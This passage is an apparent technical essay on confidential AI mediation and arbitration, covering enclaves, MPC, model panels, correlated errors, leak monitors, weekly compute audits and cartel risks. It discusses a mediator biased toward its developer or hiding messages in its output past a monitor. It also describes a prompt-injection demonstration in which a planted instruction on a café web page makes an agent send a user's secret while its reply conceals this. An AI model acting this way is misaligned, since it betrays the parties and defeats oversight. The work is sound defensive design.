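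During the 90 days before a sealed record's key is destroyed, a hardware attack or a court order could expose files that immediate deletion would have protected. Parties with very valuable secrets might therefore keep records of only a random 5% of cases. They should draw the sample after the ruling, so that the model can't behave better in the cases chosen for review. A 5% sample would probably miss a single unfair ruling.

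### Asking several models

The parties can also compare the mediator with other models before releasing a result. Suppose three models from different developers each propose a price for the house, and a program announces the middle one. If they propose 495, 505 and 590, the price is 505. The third model's preference for sellers has moved the price by no more than 10, because the price would have been between 495 and 505 whatever that model proposed. This narrow range also limits any message the model could hide in the price. But if a second model also favors sellers and the proposals are 505, 585 and 590, the price is 585.

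Voting is therefore most useful against faults that one model has and the others don't, such as a backdoor or a hidden loyalty to its developer. Running several copies of one model adds almost nothing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of copies of one model and found that, on one dataset, the errors of Qwen3 copies had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean they always made the same mistakes. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either.

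Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a mixed panel adds. He asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

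The panel included GPT-4o and other models that are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted 2.3%. The result rests on 17 problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

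Answering legal questions is closer to what an arbitrator does. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

That last figure suggests a better use for a panel when the mediator reports "no deal". Nobody can easily prove that no compromise exists, but the parties can recognise a good one. If three models search for a deal and only one finds it, the parties shouldn't let the other two outvote it. A program can check the proposal against both sides' limits and apply the agreed pricing rule, so the model that found the deal can't also choose who benefits from it. Each additional proposal may reveal something about the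 other side, so the program should pass on only one.

A ruling has no such test, so the parties have to decide how many votes a ruling requires. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models to choose thresholds when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. It finds that shared errors can change the best threshold and leave some risk of error no matter how large the committee is. If a finding of "breach" would release money that the supplier could never recover, the firms might require a unanimous vote and send every other case to a human. Kohli's results suggest that the firms should allow an appeal even after a unanimous ruling.

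### Errors and preferences that models share

Choosing better models may make shared mistakes more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

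Different models can also err in the same direction. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict the outcomes of 568 questions. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their answers would have kept most of the bias. He also reports a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, but that figure is harder to interpret, because two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any particular misconception.

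There is less evidence on whether models share preferences that would affect a mediation. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' stated preferences become more alike as the models get larger. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), models from different developers gave the same answer to questions about values 72.2% of the time, only slightly less often than models from the same developer (76.8%).

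In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. The models ranked question types similarly, with a median correlation of about 0.79, but agreed less about occupational tasks, at about 0.5 to 0.6. All 20 tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. An arbitrator has to give unwelcome answers, so a panel of models that share this reluctance might return "cannot decide" too often. The results don't show that a panel would favour one side, because the models were choosing between tasks, not between buyers and sellers.

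A preference for familiar writing is a more direct threat, because the parties may use their own AIs to write their submissions. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked models from four families to choose between answers written by models from the same families. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, to avoid mistaking better writing for favouritism. An answer got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the others. The supplier may therefore have a small, unintended advantage if its AI and the arbitrator belong to the same family.

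Order mattered even more. When Awuni and colleagues showed the judges the same two answers in reverse order, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. The judges were models from older families, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so the rate may be lower now. Checking for this is still worthwhile because it takes only one extra run. The firms can run the arbitrator once with the supplier's evidence first and once with the customer's first, and treat different rulings as "cannot decide". They can also have one neutral model rewrite both submissions in the same style, though it might leave out an important detail.

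### Older models as a check

Forethought's author suggested running an older model alongside the current one. The older model may be too weak to hide a plan of its own, and its errors may be less like those of the newest models. In Wang and colleagues' occupational tasks, models tended to agree more with others of similar strength.

But an older model will often disagree with the current one because it is worse at judging disputes. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking another's answers underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Suppose an older model misjudges 200 of 1,000 disputes and the current model is biased in another ten. If the models disagree on all of these, reviewers would have to read 210 cases to find the ten biased results. Each review also reveals the parties' secrets to another person.

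Older models are more useful for narrow checks than for second rulings. An older model could confirm that every document the arbitrator cites exists, that the dates in the ruling match the evidence, or that a proposed deal respects the conditions each side wrote down. When two rulings are well supported, a biased mediator could still choose the one it favors, but these checks would make it harder to justify a ruling with invented reasons.

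## Choosing a combination of measures

In the table, "closed" means a measure blocks an attack route as long as its assumptions hold, such as two servers not colluding. "Narrowed" means it makes the abuse harder or limits the damage, and "open" means it does little or nothing.

| Attack route | Fixed procedure | Encrypted inference | Enclave | Single use | Restricted output | Execution proof | Result checks |
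|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reading | Closed | Closed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open | Open | Open |
| Substitution | Closed | Open | Narrowed | Open | Open | Closed | Narrowed |
| Manipulation by a party | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed | Open | Narrowed |
| Disclosure | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed | Open | Open |
| Carry-over | Closed | Narrowed | Open | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
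| Biased choice | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed | Open | Narrowed |
| Persuasion | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Open | Open |
| Unsanctioned action | Closed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open | Closed | Open | Open |
| **Main cost** | Judgement about anything nobody specified | Hours per proposal, and only small models | A little speed, plus a guarded host | Precedent, and memory between sessions | Explanations and new compromises | Dozens of times the computing, or a second machine | Extra runs, and records that someone has to keep |

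Enclaves reduce the risk of operator reading and substitution but don't eliminate it, because researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware. Encrypted inference doesn't prevent substitution unless the protocol also detects servers that deviate from it. The ratings for restricted output assume that the mediator can only choose from a short list of permitted answers and has no access to tools.

A fixed procedure closes every route because it has no judgement to abuse, but the same routes then exist in the AIs advising each party. When a job needs a shared model, the strongest practical combination is probably an enclave, single use, restricted output and a proof or repeat of the run. This combination closes the routes of substitution, carry-over, persuasion and unsanctioned action, and narrows the other four. Only a fixed procedure closes the routes of manipulation, disclosure and biased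 choice, because they come from letting a model read both sides' files and use its judgement, which is the reason for having an AI mediator.

### A built system under attack

Duddu and He have published what is probably the fullest test of a working system of this kind, which builds on the idea Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025. It runs an open model in an enclave and adds two defences against leaks through the answer. A session has four steps:

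1. The parties send encrypted inputs. The enclave decrypts them and signs a hash of each, so that a party can later confirm which files the model used.
2. The model answers. Duddu and He trained it beforehand to withhold a list of sensitive items, even while they altered its internal numbers to push it towards revealing them. This method is called latent adversarial training.
3. A second language model, the monitor, checks the answer for leaks, including paraphrased ones. If it finds any, another run of the same model rewrites the answer without the secret.
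4. The enclave signs statements that link the weights, instructions, inputs, answer and monitor's verdict. The answering model always generates a fixed number of tokens, so the time it takes doesn't reveal the length of the answer.

Duddu and He tested three tasks. In the first, one party submits a private document and others ask questions about it. In the second, several parties submit private collections and learn only which categories they have in common. For example, three clinics could find out which classes of drug they all prescribe. In the third, parties search a private database.

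The tests used public texts and treated the names, places, dates and contact details in them as secrets. The attackers knew which items they wanted and optimised their queries to extract them, which made the tests harsher than many real attacks. The table gives the range across three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

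| Task | Attacks that leaked a secret, enclave only | With both defences | Task score, enclave only | With both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 59–100% | 1–3% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Categories in common | 49–100% | 2–4% | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Database search | 80–100% | 0–3% | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 |

The first column of results shows how little an enclave does to prevent disclosure. The hardware kept the operator out, but a hostile party could usually get a secret by asking for it cleverly.

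Both defences were necessary. When attackers asked one model to describe or spell out secrets from the database, training alone raised leakage from 67% to 89%. Adding the monitor cut it to 5%. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but one model's score for finding common categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Scores on unrelated tests of knowledge and common sense fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

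The monitor was the main cause of delay in the first two tasks. A model took 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question without the monitor's check, 10.5 to 11.8 seconds with it, and about 40 seconds if the answer needed rewriting. The signed statements added less than 0.2%, plus about a minute at startup to hash the weights.

Searching the database took much longer because the model read every record for every query to hide which ones were relevant. This reduced an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%. At 1.9 to 3.2 seconds per record, one search of 100,000 records would take two to four days. Duddu and He consider this method impractical for larger databases, although parties who search at the same time can share the work.

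Duddu and He warn that their leakage rates are lower bounds. A standard tool identified the sensitive items, and the system neither protected nor counted anything the tool missed. It looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, so it would probably overlook a sentence implying that the supplier was nearly bankrupt. They also used one model, Qwen3-8B, as both the monitor and the judge of paraphrased leaks, so a hint too subtle for it to detect could have passed the monitor and gone uncounted. Even by this measure, the monitor missed a quarter of the real leaks in its worst result.

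A 3% leakage rate is also less reassuring when a party can ask many questions. If each hostile question had an independent 3% chance of success, 100 questions would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one secret. The system therefore still needs a limit on the number of questions.

The tests covered hostile parties but not a misaligned model, which could reveal the buyer's limit through a code that the monitor had never seen. The results support using this system as an extra layer where the parties need free text, but they are weak evidence that it could replace a short list of permitted answers.

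### Three designs

The three designs below suit jobs that need different amounts of judgement. Their delays are rough estimates.

| | Price match between two firms | Talks on a conditional pause | Weekly audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Price set in advance, two-party MPC, one binding run | Menu in MPC, then one AI instance in a jointly guarded enclave that fills in a form | Committed records, fixed checks, a new enclave instance each week, a run counter, repeat runs and a one-word answer |
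| Maximum leakage | 1 bit | About 20 bits | 1 bit a week, or 52 bits a year |
| Expected delay | Seconds to run, days to prepare | About a day to run, weeks to prepare | Hours to run, months to set up |
| Whom the parties must still trust | The valuer, the authors of the MPC software and each firm's own AI provider | The chipmakers, the guards and the developer of the model | The chipmakers, the host and whoever measures the chips' activity |
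| First thing likely to fail | Both firms consult the same AI provider | Cautious positions produce a false "no deal" | The company uses chips it never declared |

Suppose one firm wants to buy a patent from another, and they use a price match. An outside valuer names a price before either firm says what it would accept. Each firm then enters 1 to accept or 0 to refuse, and the circuit, a single AND gate, returns "deal" only if both entered 1.

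A firm that enters 0 learns nothing, because the result is "no deal" whatever the other firm entered. A firm that enters 1 learns the other's answer, but has to go through with the deal if both accept. The circuit is simple enough for a completely fair protocol, so neither firm can get the result without the other getting it too.

Splitting the difference would capture slightly more of the possible gains on average if both firms bargained perfectly, but it would reveal far more about their limits. The fixed price seems better for firms that will compete or negotiate again.

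The cryptography is unlikely to be the weakest part of the system, because each firm's limit probably appears in its emails, spreadsheets and conversations with an AI before anyone runs the circuit. If both firms ask the same provider's AI what the patent is worth, that provider holds both answers.

In the pause talks, two AI developers would each slow down if the other did, but neither wants to reveal how far ahead it is or what would make it stop. They begin with a menu of 24 packages, each combining one of three pause lengths, one of two definitions of what has to stop and one of four conditions. Each developer marks the packages it would accept. A secure multi-party computation (MPC) then picks the package with the longest pause from those both marked, using an agreed order to break ties, and the result is binding.

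If nothing matches, the developers can move to a second stage. A model in an enclave reads each side's confidential explanation and fills in a form of 20 optional clauses that both sides drafted beforehand. Human negotiators decide whether to accept its proposal. A blank form means the model found nothing to propose.

The talks can end in one of 24 deals from the menu or one of 2²⁰ completed forms, so they can reveal only slightly more than 20 bits. A free-text proposal could describe a security weakness or a training method.

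The rules should also specify what information is kept after the talks. In the invention sales that Bottazzi and Park simulated, the buyer received the disclosed details if there was a deal, because it was paying for them. In the pause talks, the enclave should release only the terms and erase everything else, even if the talks succeed.

Choosing the model is hard because the parties themselves make some of the best ones. Neither would trust the other's model, and a third developer might profit from a pause that applied only to its rivals. An open model published before the talks is a reasonable compromise, but it may be weaker and could still be biased for or against slowing AI development. Governments might target the machine that runs the model, so the two sides should guard it together.

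The talks are most likely to fail because each developer hides its flexibility. If both mark only their favorite packages, hoping the other will be more generous, the menu may return "no deal" even though both would have accepted a three-month pause.

**The weekly audit.** If the developers agree to pause, each will want evidence that the other has done so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes accounting for computing power. The organisation under inspection declares what its chips have been doing, and the verifier checks that permitted activities explain all its large-scale AI computing. An audit on these lines could run as follows:

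1. The developer publishes a hash of the week's records, so that it can't change them later.
2. Ordinary code adds up the hours of chip use and compares them with electricity readings.
3. A new instance of the agreed model reads a random sample of job records and judges whether they match the declared work.
4. A separate program returns "consistent" or "needs inspection" at a fixed time. A crash counts as "needs inspection".
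5. A counter allows one run a week. A second machine repeats some of the runs, chosen after the results are fixed.

The 52-bit limit covers only the automatic answers. A human inspection could reveal far more than the answer that triggered it, so a verifier who wanted to see more would welcome false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per week, an honest developer would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The plan could therefore require a second model to confirm an alarm before anyone visits, and restrict what the inspectors may see.

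Early pilots suggest that preparation would take much longer than the audit itself. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied the test. Once both were in the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2 and the biology questions were already public, so neither side risked revealing a secret.

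*Double Blind Evals* describes a more realistic pilot, which used Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and secret safety-test prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Singapore's AI safety institute. The main bottleneck was the legal agreements and code review, not the computing.

The pilot's design has a useful way for one side to keep parts of its code secret, provided the enclave guarantees that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to fit this rule was too much work, so some of the code escaped inspection, and the evaluator accepted the risk. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluator had to trust Google to vouch for a machine running Google's own model. A weekly audit of a rival's pause would need to remove both weaknesses.

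Even a perfect audit would miss training on chips that the developer never declared.

### Where the measures conflict

If the mediator's actions are hidden from everyone, nobody can investigate when it goes wrong. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called "confine or declare". Private data stays in the enclave by default. Before the AI sends any of it out, the system records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the affected user can read. A second enclave keeps the log so that the provider can't secretly alter or delete entries.

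In the demonstration, a user tells an agent a secret and later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a planted instruction that makes the agent send the secret to another address. The agent's reply mentions only the opening hours, but the log records that the secret was sent. A second agent inside the enclave then reads the conversation and reports the cause to the provider without revealing the secret.

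Logging added only 0.44% to the average time for 723 tasks, each of which took the agent about two and a half minutes. But it records leaks instead of preventing them. Shiina and colleagues also leave out data that combines several users' information, which is what a mediator produces. If the late-delivery arbitrator ran a search based on both firms' files, neither firm could safely read the log entry. The parties could give the log to a neutral auditor, but they would then have to trust the auditor too.

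**Deletion conflicts with query limits** because a new instance has no record that a party has already asked 20 versions of the same question. AI companies face a similar problem when they look for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who want to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. OpenAI, by contrast, is testing a system that keeps no customer data and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. Shiina and colleagues point out that repeated signals could still add up to a larger disclosure.

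Parties who want a leading model may therefore find that its provider's safety rules don't allow immediate deletion. They should check this before designing anything else. To enforce query limits alone, the system needs to keep only the number of runs. In the weekly audit, that number carries less than six bits of information a year, and both sides already know what it should be.

**Narrow outputs can rule out useful compromises.** The form in the pause talks can't include a clause that nobody thought of in advance. The developers could allow free text and filter it as Duddu and He do, but that would remove any useful limit on what the answer could reveal.

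If the model returns a blank form, the two sides can ask whether it has a proposal that doesn't fit the form, which adds one bit to its output. If the answer is yes, one trusted person from each side can read the proposal in a closed room, and the two can decide together whether to release it. This still exposes secrets to two people, and a persuasive model could influence both of them. It is probably worth the risk only when the alternative is no agreement.

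### Cartels and plotters

The price match would work just as well for two rival firms that wanted to fix prices. Each firm's interest in a higher price would stay hidden unless the other agreed to it too. A weekly audit could confirm that neither was undercutting the other, and deletion would leave competition authorities with less evidence. Forethought acknowledges this danger, as well as crime rings and coup plots, and adds that small groups with clear interests often find it easier to act together than the public does.

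Forethought nevertheless expects that speeding up some versions of the technology would do more good than harm. Better coordination could prevent wars, help AI developers choose caution and help the rest of society resist these abuses. Forethought also thinks somebody will almost inevitably build the technology, so careful builders should influence which versions spread first. Open group facilitation and widely available tools for finding weaknesses in an organisation's rules, for example, have little potential for misuse. Forethought still calls the overall balance an open question.

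The claim that builders can choose safer versions is weak for small calculations. A price match needs only one logic gate, so two determined firms could run it whatever the developers of AI mediators decided. Firms may not even need to communicate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no direct way to communicate with each other.

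Confidential mediation can still cause harm. According to the same source, open discussion between AI agents is the easiest kind of collusion to detect, because investigators can monitor the messages. Encrypted mediation would prevent this monitoring. It could also help cartels in markets with many firms or complicated products, where competitors struggle to agree on terms just by watching one another's prices.

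Builders have more influence over mediations that need a leading model, a guarded data centre or a contract that courts will enforce. A provider could require the parties to register who is negotiating and about what, publish the outcome, or keep a sealed record that a court could open. These conditions would deter most price-fixers and place little burden on an honest buyer and seller. They would be much less useful against plotters who already control the government, because those plotters might also control the courts and be able to open everyone else's records.

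The pause talks are a hard case because two competitors would be meeting in secret to agree to hold back their products, which is also what a cartel does. The developers could reduce suspicion by asking a competition authority to approve the signed plan and by publishing any deal, while keeping their private positions secret. Publishing the deal but not the positions is a sensible default for any mediation that affects people who aren't taking part.

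### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should ask these questions in order and send the design back at the first one without a satisfactory answer. This can avoid running the later tests on a design that already needs changes.

1. **Should this negotiation be confidential?** Identify who outside it could suffer, and decide what they or a regulator will be able to see.
2. **What is each secret worth, and to whom?** Compare its value with the cost of an attack.
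3. **Which steps need an AI?** Move every sum, deadline, price rule and format check into ordinary code or MPC.
4. **Have all parties signed the same plan?** It should name the exact model, instructions, input limits and permitted outputs. Rebuild the program, compare the hashes and list any code that nobody outside its owner has inspected.
5. **What can a hostile party submit?** Give a tester the plan and a copy of the model, and let them rehearse. Include evidence that is genuine but selective, as well as planted instructions.
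6. **How much can the answers reveal?** Count every possible output, including error messages and timing. Multiply the bits per run by the number of runs, then compare the total with the size of the smallest valuable secret.
7. **Who could read the files?** Name the host, the key holders, the chipmakers and every group that could do it by colluding. Ask which of them a government could compel.
8. **What remains afterwards?** Check logs, caches, snapshots, sealed records and the provider's retention rules.
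9. **Who counts the runs?** Find out who can restart the system after a crash, since that person may be able to grant extra runs.
10. **How would the parties detect a different model?** For a valuable case, insist on a check of that particular run.
11. **Could the result be unfair and still pass?** Swap the parties' names and the order of their evidence. Where possible, choose a rule that allows only one correct answer.
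12. **What happens when something goes wrong?** Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of private AI systems. The plan should name who hears an appeal and who can stop a run. It should also require new signatures after every update, because an update changes the program that the parties approved.
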